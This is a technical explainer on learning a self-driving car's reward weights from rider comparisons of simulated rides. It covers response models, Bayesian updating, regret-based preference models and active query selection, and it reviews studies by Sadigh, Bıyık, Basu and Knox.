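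Until then nothing looks wrong, because the negative weight predicts the rider's answers correctly whenever speed and braking go together. Tien and colleagues found that hiding a relevant variable from the program can make this kind of error worse. This problem arises in practice, since a few participants in the 2017 study judged the rides by aspects of driving that the researchers had not measured.

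When an omitted feature doesn't vary with any measured one, the program can't attribute that feature's influence on the rider's answers to another feature, so the answers look erratic. The planner then gives the missing feature no weight. For example, Knox and colleagues write that a reward function that counts progress but not passenger experience may produce a car with high acceleration and jerk.

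### Learning an extra feature from the answers

Katz and colleagues tried to fill such gaps automatically. They began with four hand-designed features, for lane keeping, speed keeping, heading and collision avoidance. They then added a fifth, which a small neural network computes from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusts the network and the weights on the features together, so that the ride a person picked scores higher than the one they rejected.

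Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that the program chose based on their earlier answers, then a standard set of 75 used to test its predictions. The extra feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15, by between 2% and 21%. The exception already had the highest accuracy with the four original features. For one participant, the network had learned a preference for being to the left of the other car and keeping up with traffic. The first version's only information about the other car was its distance, so it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two, they found that this person preferred to be ahead. So engineers still have to decide what to measure, even if they no longer have to write the formula.

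With the original four features, the best trajectories for nearly all participants were almost identical. With the fifth, they varied, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided a collision. This shows that the method can make a car drive differently for different people, but participants never rated these rides, so we don't know whether they would like them. The network has about 600 adjustable numbers and was fitted to 70 answers per person (the other 30 were used to pick the best networks), so some of the variation may be chance. All the questions also showed the same lane change by the other car. Few customers would answer 100 questions, so a company would probably do better to learn the fifth feature from many riders at once, which Katz and colleagues suggest as future work.

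### Dropping the weighted sum

A weighted sum can only express that more of a feature is better or that less is better. Many riders probably like a time headway of about 2 seconds and dislike both 1 and 4. Engineers can express this preference by adding the square of the headway $h$ as a second feature, but they have to anticipate that it will be needed. A score of $40h - 10h^2$ then gives 30 points at 1 second, 40 at 2 and 0 at 4.

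Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, remove the need to anticipate it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, here over all the ways in which the score could depend on the features. Its main assumption is that rides with similar features have similar scores. The strength of the link between rides $i$ and $j$, with feature lists $\Psi_i$ and $\Psi_j$, is essentially

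$$\exp\left(-\theta\,\lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2\right)$$

With $\theta = 1$, the link between two rides is 0.78 if they are half a unit apart and 0.02 if they are two units apart. When a rider picks a ride, the estimated scores of that ride and its near neighbours go up, while those of distant rides barely change and stay uncertain. The features still need to be scaled, because one with large values would otherwise dominate the distance.

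In a driving simulation with four features and up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process predicted simulated riders better than a weighted sum when their true scores involved squares and products of features. When the true scores were a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster and the Gaussian process caught up later. The test with people used a robot playing mini-golf, with shot speed and angle as the features. After 15 questions from each of ten people, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their test answers and the weighted sum 62%. Each person answered only five test questions, so the gap is about six answers in 50. People's ratings of the resulting shots are more convincing, at 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the weighted sum. But the task favored the Gaussian process, because a weighted sum always recommends an extreme speed and angle, and some of the targets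 were in the middle.

A Gaussian process needs more data and computation than a weighted sum. Dividing each feature into low, medium and high gives 81 combinations for four features and 2,187 for seven. A rider doesn't have to judge them all, because the method assumes that similar combinations have similar value, but answers about some combinations still reveal little about very different ones. Bıyık and colleagues list the computing load with many features as a limitation. The method also produces no feature weights, so engineers can't directly check how much speed a rider would trade for a metre of gap. For a car, it seems sensible to start with a weighted sum, add a squared term where riders might plausibly prefer a middle value, and turn to a Gaussian process only if the predictions remain poor.

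### Riders whose priorities change

A rider may become less patient after ten minutes behind a tractor. But a change in driving doesn't by itself prove that the rider's weights have changed. The moderate rider prefers the wide-gap overtake, but if no wide gap appears, the same weights favour the bolder small-gap overtake (score 106) over waiting (102.5). *Drive My Way* (2026), which adapts a driving model to individual drivers, reports a similar pattern, in which measures such as headway and acceleration vary between scenarios but the drivers stay distinct from one another.

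Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, designed a method for riders whose weights really do change. It gives each rider two sets of weights, such as a patient and an impatient one, and a rule for switching between them. A hierarchical query has three parts. The rider first watches a short ride that sets the scene, perhaps one in which another car cuts in. They then choose between two continuations, and finally between two continuations of the one they chose. The probability of being impatient in the next part depends on the ride just seen:

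$$P(\text{impatient}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \cdot \phi}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features of that ride, and $\alpha$ is a list of weights that the program also has to learn. The program never observes the mood directly, so it adds up the probability of the rider's answers over every possible sequence of moods.

For example, suppose a rider lets a merging car in 90% of the time when patient and 20% of the time when impatient, and being cut off makes them impatient with a probability of 60%. After being cut off, they let the next car in with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. A program with one set of weights would model these nearly even answers as indifference.

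In simulation, the method recovered both sets of weights but took hundreds of queries. The study with real people had ten participants and used five features. The researchers first used 50 hierarchical queries to learn a general starting estimate that favoured legal driving, then adapted it to each person. Participants rated how much they would like to ride in cars that used their learned weights, altered versions of those weights, or random weights. They rated the learned weights highest.

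Participants differed widely in how much they cared about keeping to the lane centre and away from the road edge, and their weights on alignment with the road also varied. They agreed closely only on speed, which had a high positive weight, and closeness to other cars, which had a high negative weight. Individuals did not show clearly separate patient and impatient sets of weights. The average scores under a person's two sets differed by only 6% to 12%, and ratings did not depend noticeably on mood.

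Moods may still matter despite the study's results. Basu and colleagues suggest that their simulator was not realistic enough to make anyone angry, and that the system used most of its queries to learn to drive legally. The shared starting estimate may also have made everyone's weights more similar. Riders may still want different speeds and headways, even though they agreed on the speed and collision-avoidance features. Nearly everyone will reject a near-collision, so a feature dominated by near-collisions is a poor measure of whether someone prefers to be 1.2 or 2 seconds behind a lorry. The 2017 study measured headway directly and found that drivers differed widely when following another car.

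If the cause of a change in preferences is visible, such as the type of road or the time spent behind a slower vehicle, it is simpler to measure that cause and learn separate weights for each case. Seven features in two contexts would need 14 weights, so it is best to separate only the weights that plausibly change.

### Checking a feature set

Engineers can make most of these checks before a rider answers any questions:

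1. Let a few people watch rides and comment aloud. Every repeated complaint needs a feature that would register it.
2. For each feature, write down the unit, how the program summarises it over the ride, and whether riders could prefer a middle value.
3. Look for two features that count the same outcome. Knox and colleagues' example is a collision penalty alongside a penalty for repair costs, which both count damage to the car.
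4. Scale each feature by its range over ordinary rides, and keep that scale fixed while learning.
5. Compute the features for the whole pool of questions. If two of them nearly always rise and fall together, add pairs of rides in which only one changes.
6. Score some pairs of rides whose order nobody would dispute. When Knox and colleagues did this with nine published reward functions for driving, seven scored a trip that crashes halfway above leaving the car parked.

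Once the answers come in, some patterns suggest that the set is still inadequate:

- A rider repeats an answer that the model treats as a mistake. A slip would probably not recur, so the rider may be responding to something unmeasured.
- Riders answer differently, but their best trajectories come out almost the same.
- A weight has an implausible sign, or remains uncertain after many questions.
- Predictions are good for the kind of road in the questions and poor for another.
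- The model predicts the rider's choices well, but the rider dislikes the trajectory that the planner picks as best.

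## Turning answers into weights

Once engineers have chosen the features, they need a response model to turn a rider's answers into weights, since someone who slightly prefers the slower of two rides may still pick the faster one when the same pair comes up again. Most work on comparing simulated rides uses the logistic model, in which the probability of choosing ride A over ride B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (f(A) - f(B))}}$$

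As before, $f$ stands for a ride's feature values and $w$ for the weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results, which gives A's score minus B's. The rest of the formula turns that difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rider picks A half the time. They pick A 73% of the time if it is ahead by one point, 88% if it is ahead by two and 95% if it is ahead by three. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, trace the rule to economics and psychology, where it is a common model of choice. It is also the two-option case of the rule that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies to demonstrations.

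Riders differ in how reliably they pick the ride they prefer. To represent this, engineers multiply the score difference by a number $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the rider guesses, and as $\beta$ grows they make fewer mistakes. Dividing all the weights in the lorry example by ten had the same effect as setting $\beta$ to 0.1.

The answers depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the weights. A rider with weights of 1 and 3 and a $\beta$ of 2 has the same chance of giving any answer as one with weights of 2 and 6 and a $\beta$ of 1, so no number of comparisons can distinguish strong feelings from careful answering. If a rider never makes mistakes, even the size of this product can't be learned, because they always pick the ride with the higher score. Their answers can show only the ratios between weights, which are all the planner needs.

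### One answer from one of three riders

Suppose there are two features, speed and gap, both scaled from 0 to 1. Ride A is fast and close to other cars (speed 1.0, gap 0.2), and ride B is slower with more room (speed 0.4, gap 0.9). The feature differences, A minus B, are 0.6 for speed and −0.7 for gap. The program is given three types of rider, one of which matches the person answering, and starts with a probability of 1/3 for each.

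| Rider | Weights (speed, gap) | A's score minus B's | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B | Probability after the answer "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-first | 1, 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 2, 2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Speed-first | 3, 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The rider picks B. The program multiplies each possible rider's starting probability of one third by the chance that such a rider would pick B, which gives 0.273, 0.183 and 0.083. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.539, to get the last column. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior, the probabilities of the possible weights after the answers so far. The posterior becomes the starting point for the next answer. If the program repeats the question and the rider picks B again, the posterior moves to 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06.

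The assumed noise level determines how far one answer moves the probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the same answer barely changes them, giving 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. With $\beta$ at 5, it gives 0.58, 0.42 and 0.002. If the program assumes no mistakes, it rules out the speed-first rider and leaves the other two equally likely, since both would always pick B. Assuming a moderate amount of noise is therefore useful, because it lets the program learn from how often someone picks a ride as well as from which ride they pick.

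### Weights that can take any value

Real riders don't come in three types. With seven features and ten possible values for each weight there would already be ten million combinations to update, so programs usually work with a sample of them. For any one combination, the program can still multiply its starting probability by the probability of each answer so far. The Metropolis algorithm uses this product to guide a random walk:

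1. Start from any permitted set of weights.
2. Propose a small random change to them.
3. Compute the product for the old and new weights.
4. If the new product is higher, move there. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put.
5. Record the current weights and go back to step 2.

After many steps, the share of time the walk has spent in each region of weights roughly matches that region's posterior probability. In the example, after the answer "B", a proposed move from the balanced weights to the gap-first ones always succeeds, because 0.82 is higher than 0.55. The reverse move succeeds 67% of the time. If 80 out of 100 recorded samples put gap above speed, there is about an 80% chance that this rider does too. The average of the samples can serve as a single estimate of the rider's weights.

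Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a version of this algorithm for driving comparisons. To speed it up, they replace the logistic formula during sampling with a simpler one, which gives an answer a probability of 1 if the weights agree with it and $e^{-d}$ if they disagree by $d$ points. In the three-rider example, this gives 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The speed-first rider's probability is almost right, but the two riders who favour B now have equal probabilities.

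They also limit the length of the weight list (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to 1. No permitted weights can then produce a score difference above 0.92 between rides A and B, so if $\beta$ stays at 1, the model can't represent anyone who picks B more than 72% of the time. Engineers who limit the weights need larger feature values or a separate $\beta$ to make up for this.

In simulations, where the true weights are known, researchers often measure success by the angle between the true and sampled weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) averages the cosine of this angle over 100 samples. An average of 1 means that the weights in every sample have exactly the right ratios. If the rider in the example is in fact gap-first, the average rises from 0.83 before the answer to 0.90 after it.

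### Letting riders say more than A or B

A rider who sees little difference between two rides has to toss a coin if A and B are the only buttons. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" button and a number $\delta$ for the smallest score difference a rider can perceive. The chance of picking A becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

with the matching formula for B, and "about equal" takes up the remaining probability. With $\delta = 1$, the balanced rider would press the new button 46% of the time, the speed-first rider 37% and the gap-first rider 30%. The answer "about equal" therefore moves the three probabilities to 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32 for the gap-first, balanced and speed-first riders. It is real evidence for a balanced trade-off.

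In their simulations, which included a driving task, the extra "about equal" button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. But the simulated riders followed the same formula that the program used to interpret their answers, and the people in the later user study had only the two ordinary options. Whether real riders press "about equal" for the assumed reason is still an open question, since some may press it out of boredom.

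A rider who answers "I don't know" may have a clear preference between two types of driving but be unable to see which clip shows which. The safest treatment is to discard the answer. In 2022, Knox and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers but counted "same" as half a choice for each ride.

A rider can also name the feature that decided the choice, as in the 2018 study by Basu and colleagues. Their model gives each feature $i$ a probability proportional to

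$$e^{\beta_f \, w_i \, |f_i(A) - f_i(B)|}$$

so people tend to name a feature if they care about it and the two rides differ on it. The formula needs features defined so that more is better, because a strongly negative weight would make an important feature almost impossible to name.

Naming the reason for a choice is most useful when one ride is better on every feature. Suppose ride A has a speed of 1.0 and a gap of 0.9, and ride B has a speed of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2. All three riders pick A more than 92% of the time, so the choice barely helps tell them apart. If the rider then names the gap as the reason, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, the same as after the original answer "B". With the original pair, naming the gap would add only as much as repeating the comparison.

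The model treats the choice and the named feature as independent given the weights, so it allows a person to pick the ride with the smaller gap and say that the gap decided it. Basu and colleagues mention the obvious alternative of allowing only reasons that fit the choice, but they didn't use it.

### The 2018 test of feature questions

Basu and colleagues first tried the method on simulated riders with 20 different sets of true weights, asking up to 40 rounds of questions. When the riders answered perfectly, the program with feature questions gave the true weights a much higher probability than the one with comparisons alone. A car driving by the weights learned with feature questions also lost less of the rider's true score. The improvement in the ratios between the weights was smaller, though still statistically significant (p = .02).

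To make the simulated riders more realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few people and estimated $\beta$, which measures how reliably they answered. With comparisons alone, the average $\beta$ was 1.6. When a feature question followed each comparison, the $\beta$ for the comparisons rose to 5.65. For two rides half a point apart, this increase raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%.

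The two programs chose different pairs to show, and the one with feature questions favoured pairs that differed in very few features, which are probably easier to judge. The results therefore don't establish that having to give a reason makes people think harder, although the pilot participants did believe that the feature questions helped them compare. Feature questions still did better in simulations with noisy riders, but the simulated riders' comparisons were set to be more reliable under one method than the other, so the simulations don't isolate what the named features contributed.

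The method still worked when the assumption about how accurately people name features was wrong. When the simulated riders named features at random, the method did about as well as using comparisons alone, and it improved as the riders became more accurate. Letting riders skip the feature question when no feature stood out also helped. In a test with one set of true weights, the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both figures).

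Oddly, the result got much worse when the program took this skipping into account in choosing its questions, with the same probability falling to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that the more realistic response model interacted badly with their rule for selecting questions.

Ten students then trained a simulated car in both ways, with 20 rounds each. Afterwards they watched pairs of rides in 10 new situations, one from each set of learned weights, and chose the ride from the feature-question weights 74% of the time. They also rated those rides higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety and efficiency.

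This is decent evidence that the feature answers improve the result when the number of rounds is fixed. But a round with a feature question asks for two answers, so participants could give 40 answers under one method and 20 under the other. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of time. The 100 choices also came from only ten people. Still, the participants found the extra questions useful (5.8 out of 7), and a taxi service might reasonably prefer 20 pairs with reasons to 40 without, since watching the clips probably takes longer than naming a feature.

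### When the noise level or the preference changes

The pilot's two values of $\beta$ fit poorly with the logistic model, which usually has one noise level for every question, so that mistakes depend only on how close the scores are. But two rides that differ in six features may be harder to compare than two that differ in one, even if the score difference is the same. Riders also get tired. If the program assumes a $\beta$ that is too high, its estimate of the weights narrows too early, and if the $\beta$ is too low, it asks more questions than it needs.

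Accidental clicks are a particular problem because they don't depend on the scores. With $\beta$ at 5, a single click on B multiplies the odds that the rider is gap-first rather than speed-first by about 245. If engineers assume that 4% of answers are random clicks, the factor falls to about 41. They can also repeat a few pairs later in the session. If a rider gives the same answer on 82% of the repeats and doesn't remember their earlier answers, they are probably picking their preferred ride about 90% of the time.

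The basic model also assumes that the weights stay the same throughout the session, so, as Basu notes, it treats a change of mood between questions as noise. The update can't detect a gradual change either, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Ten cautious answers followed by ten bold ones produce the same posterior as those answers in a mixed order. A simple check is to fit the first and second halves of the session separately and see whether the weights differ by more than chance would explain.

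### Judging the clip or what it leads to

The logistic model scores a ride by adding up the reward within the clip. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people judge clips differently. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a seemingly certain crash with only a scrape. The model scores the first clip higher, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the first clip ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

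Their rival model is based on regret, which measures how far a ride falls short of the best possible one. If the outcome of each action is certain,

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V(\text{start}) - \left[ R(\xi) + V(\text{end}) \right]$$

where $V$ is the highest score that anyone could collect from a given situation onwards. The probability of choosing A over B is again logistic, but it now depends on B's regret minus A's.

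Comparison queries about driving usually start both rides from the same situation, so $V(\text{start})$ cancels and the regret model differs from the total-reward model only by adding $V(\text{end})$, the value of the best continuation. Suppose both rides start 60 metres behind a lorry. In ride A, the car holds its speed and earns 20 points, but when the clip stops it is 8 metres from the lorry and still closing. In ride B, it eases off early and earns 16. The best continuation from A is hard braking, worth 5 more points, and the best from B is a smooth overtake, worth 12. The total-reward model compares 20 with 16 and gives A a 98% chance of being chosen. The regret model compares 25 with 28 and gives B a 95% chance.

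If the rider picks B and the program fits the total-reward model, the fitted weights have to account for the four points the rider turned down. The program would probably lower the weight on speed, even though the rider objected to where the car was heading. The planner would then drive too slowly on an open road.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the learned function can score every action in every situation separately, the program learns how much each action reduces the best achievable score and wrongly treats this as the reward. The best action scores zero and all others score below zero. If the program learned these values exactly, maximising them would still produce the best behaviour, which may explain why the total-reward model often works even though it describes people badly.

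Small errors can spoil this. If the scores for a series of actions that leads back to its starting point add up to slightly more than zero, a program that maximises the score will tend to repeat the series forever. Knox and colleagues found that the mistake does little harm if designers deal with this problem. Their finding is less reassuring for a car with seven weights, because a weighted sum can't give each action its own score, so the mismatch distorts the weights.

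The two models also treat luck differently. Suppose a risky overtake gains some points half the time and loses 10 the other half, while staying put scores zero. Under the total-reward model, a rider who never makes mistakes prefers the successful overtake to staying put, and staying put to the failed one, whether success is worth 9 points or 11. These answers don't reveal whether the risk is worthwhile, which it is only if success is worth more than 10. Under the regret model, the rider judges the decision instead of the outcome, and so prefers staying put if success is worth 9 points and overtaking if it is worth 11. A clip of a reckless manoeuvre that happened to go well is therefore a poor basis for learning how much risk someone accepts.

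### Tests with people

In 2022, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with known rewards and penalties for reaching the destination, using different roads, collecting coins and hitting a sheep. They then asked which of two short routes people preferred and kept 1,812 answers from 50 participants who had understood the game. Regret predicted these answers better than total reward did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people chose.

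The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn good behaviour. With large amounts of data, both models got close to the best possible score, partly because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model performed worse than moving at random.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people could instead learn to answer the way a model assumes. Using the same kind of game, they showed some participants the total reward or regret of each route, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. Displaying the numbers and training people both shifted answers towards the intended model. But when people applied their training to a new game, only the total-reward training had a significant effect.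 The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even so, untrained participants' answers fitted the regret model better than the trained participants' answers fitted the total-reward model.

Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly shifted answers towards total reward, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly shift them towards regret. Each group had only nine people, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. In the original game, training people to judge total reward made their answers fit the model better, but the program learned a worse reward function from those answers.

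All these tests used grid games in which the researchers taught people what to value. A passenger brings their own values, and may not know what the best possible ride would have been. The regret model's advantage could also be smaller for driving questions, where both rides start from the same place.

Passengers may also misjudge what would happen next. A nervous rider who doubts that the car will brake for the lorry would reject ride A even if the car would have braked in time. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose adding the reward that the person expects after the clip, whether or not the expectation is right. They show theoretically that a program can still separate what people want from what they believe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model.

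For a car, the simplest remedy is to keep each clip running until the manoeuvre is over and both versions of the car are driving steadily in similar positions. The two endings then have about the same value, so the total-reward and regret models give nearly the same probabilities. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses whole trajectories for its simulated answers, but notes that the longer the ride, the harder it is to tell which part the answer was about. An overtake might take 20 seconds, and the rider may feel differently about the pull-out, the pass and the return to the lane. Asking the rider to name the feature behind the choice could recover some of that detail.

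## Choosing the next question and when to stop

Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a program would need 24 answers to single out one of ten million possible combinations of weights, even if every answer halved the number left. Real answers are less informative because riders make mistakes and many pairs make poor questions. For example, a program that draws pairs at random will often show one ride that is faster and also leaves more room than the other, and the answer reveals little because nearly every rider will pick that ride. In *APReL*, a paper that presents a software library for learning from comparisons, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh therefore call it critical to optimise what the user compares. Active querying does this by choosing each question according to how much the program expects to learn from the answer.

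### Removing as many weights as possible

In their 2017 paper on simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by a rule they call volume removal. Each answer lowers the sum of the probabilities until the program rescales them, and the amount lost is the volume removed. In the three-rider example, where ride A is fast and ride B leaves more room, the answer "B" removes 0.461 of the original total, and the answer "A" would remove 0.539.

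The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it scores a question by the smaller of the two amounts and looks for the pair of rides with the highest score:

$$\max_{A,\,B}\; \min\left\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)] \,\right\}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the possible weights, and $P(A \mid w)$ is the chance that a rider with weights $w$ picks A. The two amounts always add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the program assigns both answers the same probability.

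To construct the two rides, the program estimates the volume by averaging over sample weights drawn with the Metropolis algorithm. It then adjusts the starting situation, the other car's movements and two sets of steering and acceleration commands, step by step, until the score stops rising. Both rides must obey the physics of the car. Questions built this way can cover situations that recordings seldom contain, such as Sadigh's example of a choice between two bad outcomes.

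The program plans only one question ahead. Her thesis proves that planning further ahead would help fairly little in principle. If we ignore errors in the sampling and the search, the program removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume as the best possible strategy when it asks $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. For example, it needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions to remove 90% as much volume.

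The simulation had one other car and five features, covering the road edge, the lane, speed, heading and distance to the other car. A simulated rider with known weights answered without mistakes. The researchers compared volume removal with two simpler methods. One drew two sets of weights from the current posterior and showed the best ride under each. The other searched a ready-made list of questions instead of building new ones. Volume removal got closer to the true weights than either method (p < .0001 for both). The test had 1,999 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it counted each question in a run as a separate measurement, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

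Sadigh also let the programs choose differences in feature values directly, without producing matching rides. Active choice still helped, but building questions from scratch was no better than searching a list. Building questions therefore seems to help when they use rides because it is hard to cover all possible rides with a limited list.

In the more modest test with people, each participant started from a shared reference estimate and answered ten questions. They then rated rides based on their learned weights, a slightly altered version and a heavily altered one, and they preferred the rides based on the unaltered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concludes that the study doesn't yet show that people can personalise a car this way. She blames the features and the simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to move the estimates for people with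 different tastes far from the shared starting point.

### Why two identical rides get the top score

Two answers to a question may seem equally likely to the program because it doesn't know what the rider wants, in which case asking can be useful, or because the rider would have no idea what to say. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 study that volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases. In their example, a robot knows only that someone wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to split that range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could answer reliably.

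They also proved that two identical rides are an optimal question under this rule. With two options, the volume the program expects to remove is

$$2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance of the answer "A", averaged over the possible weights. This is never more than 0.5, and it equals 0.5 when $p$ is one half. If the rides are identical, every rider picks A half the time, so $p$ is one half and no other pair can score higher. In the three-rider example, the real pair scores 0.497 and an identical pair 0.500, although the answer to the identical pair teaches nothing.

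The rule still worked in 2017. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search usually stops at a pair of rides that no small adjustment can improve, before it reaches the useless optimum. A search that found the optimum more reliably would therefore produce worse questions.

### Subtracting the rider's own uncertainty

Their replacement scores a question by its information gain, which is how much the program expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a two-way answer with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

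$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives 1 bit for a coin toss, 0.47 bits when one answer has a 90% chance, and 0 when the answer is certain. With $q$ for the rider's answer, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(w \mid q)}{P(w)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(q \mid w)}{P(q)}\right] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

The first expression measures how much, on average, the answer raises the probability of the rider's true weights. Bayes' rule makes the two fractions equal, and splitting the logarithm gives the last form. $H(q)$ is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, which comes from the rider's hesitation.

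The table applies both rules to four pairs, with the three riders equally likely at the start.

| Pair of rides | Expected volume removed | Program's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Rider's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical rides | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Original pair: speed 1.0, gap 0.2 against speed 0.4, gap 0.9 | 0.497 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
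| Stronger contrast: speed 1, gap 0 against speed 0, gap 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| One ride better on both: speed 1.0, gap 0.9 against speed 0.4, gap 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.36 | 0.36 | under 0.001 |

Volume removal correctly rejects the last pair, but it gives the stronger contrast the same score as two identical rides. Information gain scores the stronger contrast higher than identical rides because a gap-first or speed-first rider answers it with 88% reliability. The balanced rider would still choose at random, which is one reason the gain is well below one bit.

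Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal, and planning one question ahead has a similar guarantee if the program chooses from a fixed list. But information gain depends on the response model. If the assumed $\beta$ is too high, the program treats tiny score differences as easy to judge and starts asking about them again. The model also doesn't account for the limits of eyesight. Two rides can have very different scores because of a difference in jerk that nobody can see on a screen.

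### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks: driving, an abstract mathematical system, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random weights and chose questions from 500,000 candidate pairs. Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes answering its questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" button helped volume removal considerably, because a pair of identical rides was then no longer its best choice, but information gain still performed better.

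Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve trained a physical robot arm. On each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < .005). They also said more often that they couldn't tell the two options apart when the question came from volume removal, though this difference was significant only for driving and tossing, not for the arm.

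At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < .05). This is the more important result for a car, because easier questions are little use if they don't lead to a better ride. However, each person made only one such comparison per task. Participants had also ranked the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, so ordinary customers might be less consistent.

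The APReL library includes both rules and some with a different aim. Choosing questions by information gain is meant to learn all the weights, even those that make no difference to how the car will drive. Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a rule in 2020 that uses regret instead. It finds two sets of weights for which using one in place of the other would worsen the ride most, and shows the rider the best ride under each. Bıyık and colleagues report that this kind of rule needs fewer answers when the goal is to find the best trajectory, which is usually the goal in a car. Their library lets researchers choose the rule, change the response model, or use demonstrations for a starting estimate.

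### Asking ten questions at a time

The rider has to wait while each question is built. In a 2018 study, Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79.2 seconds per driving question for the 2017 method. At that rate, 70 questions would mean about an hour and a half of waiting. They proposed choosing ten questions at once and updating the posterior only after the rider had answered them all. This cut the average to about 5.5 seconds per question, or just over six minutes for 70.

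The saving comes at the price of more questions, because the second question in a batch can't take account of the answer to the first. Simply taking the ten highest-scoring pairs makes this worse. If the best question is about pulling out into a 20-metre gap, the next best is probably about a 21-metre gap, and one answer makes the other nearly pointless. The researchers tried three ways of spreading the questions out. The most successful, successive elimination, works as follows:

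1. Take the 200 highest-scoring pairs from a pool of 500,000.
2. Find the two pairs whose feature differences are most alike.
3. Remove the lower-scoring one.
4. Repeat until ten pairs are left.

On the abstract mathematical system, asking one question at a time required the fewest answers, successive elimination came next on average, and taking the top ten was the worst of the active methods. On the driving task, the batch methods performed similarly, and all of them reached a given accuracy in much less computing time than asking one question at a time.

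Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long the rider takes to answer. Suppose watching both clips and choosing takes 20 seconds. A single question then takes about 99 seconds in total and a batched one about 25.5, so batches save time unless they need nearly four times as many questions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards batches, because the single-question method had to construct new rides while the batch methods picked from a pool computed in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that resampling the weights and searching the pool after every answer would still be slow.

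A smaller pool of questions would weaken the argument for batches. In their 2018 study, Basu and colleagues prepared 7,000 questions from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible sets of weights, after discarding weights that rewarded crashing. Each ride was the best one under some plausible weights, so riders were in effect comparing driving styles. Scoring 7,000 questions against 1,000 sample weights takes seven million evaluations of the logistic formula, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. With a pool that size, a company could probably ask single questions without making anyone wait, and keep batches for surveys where many people answer at the same time.

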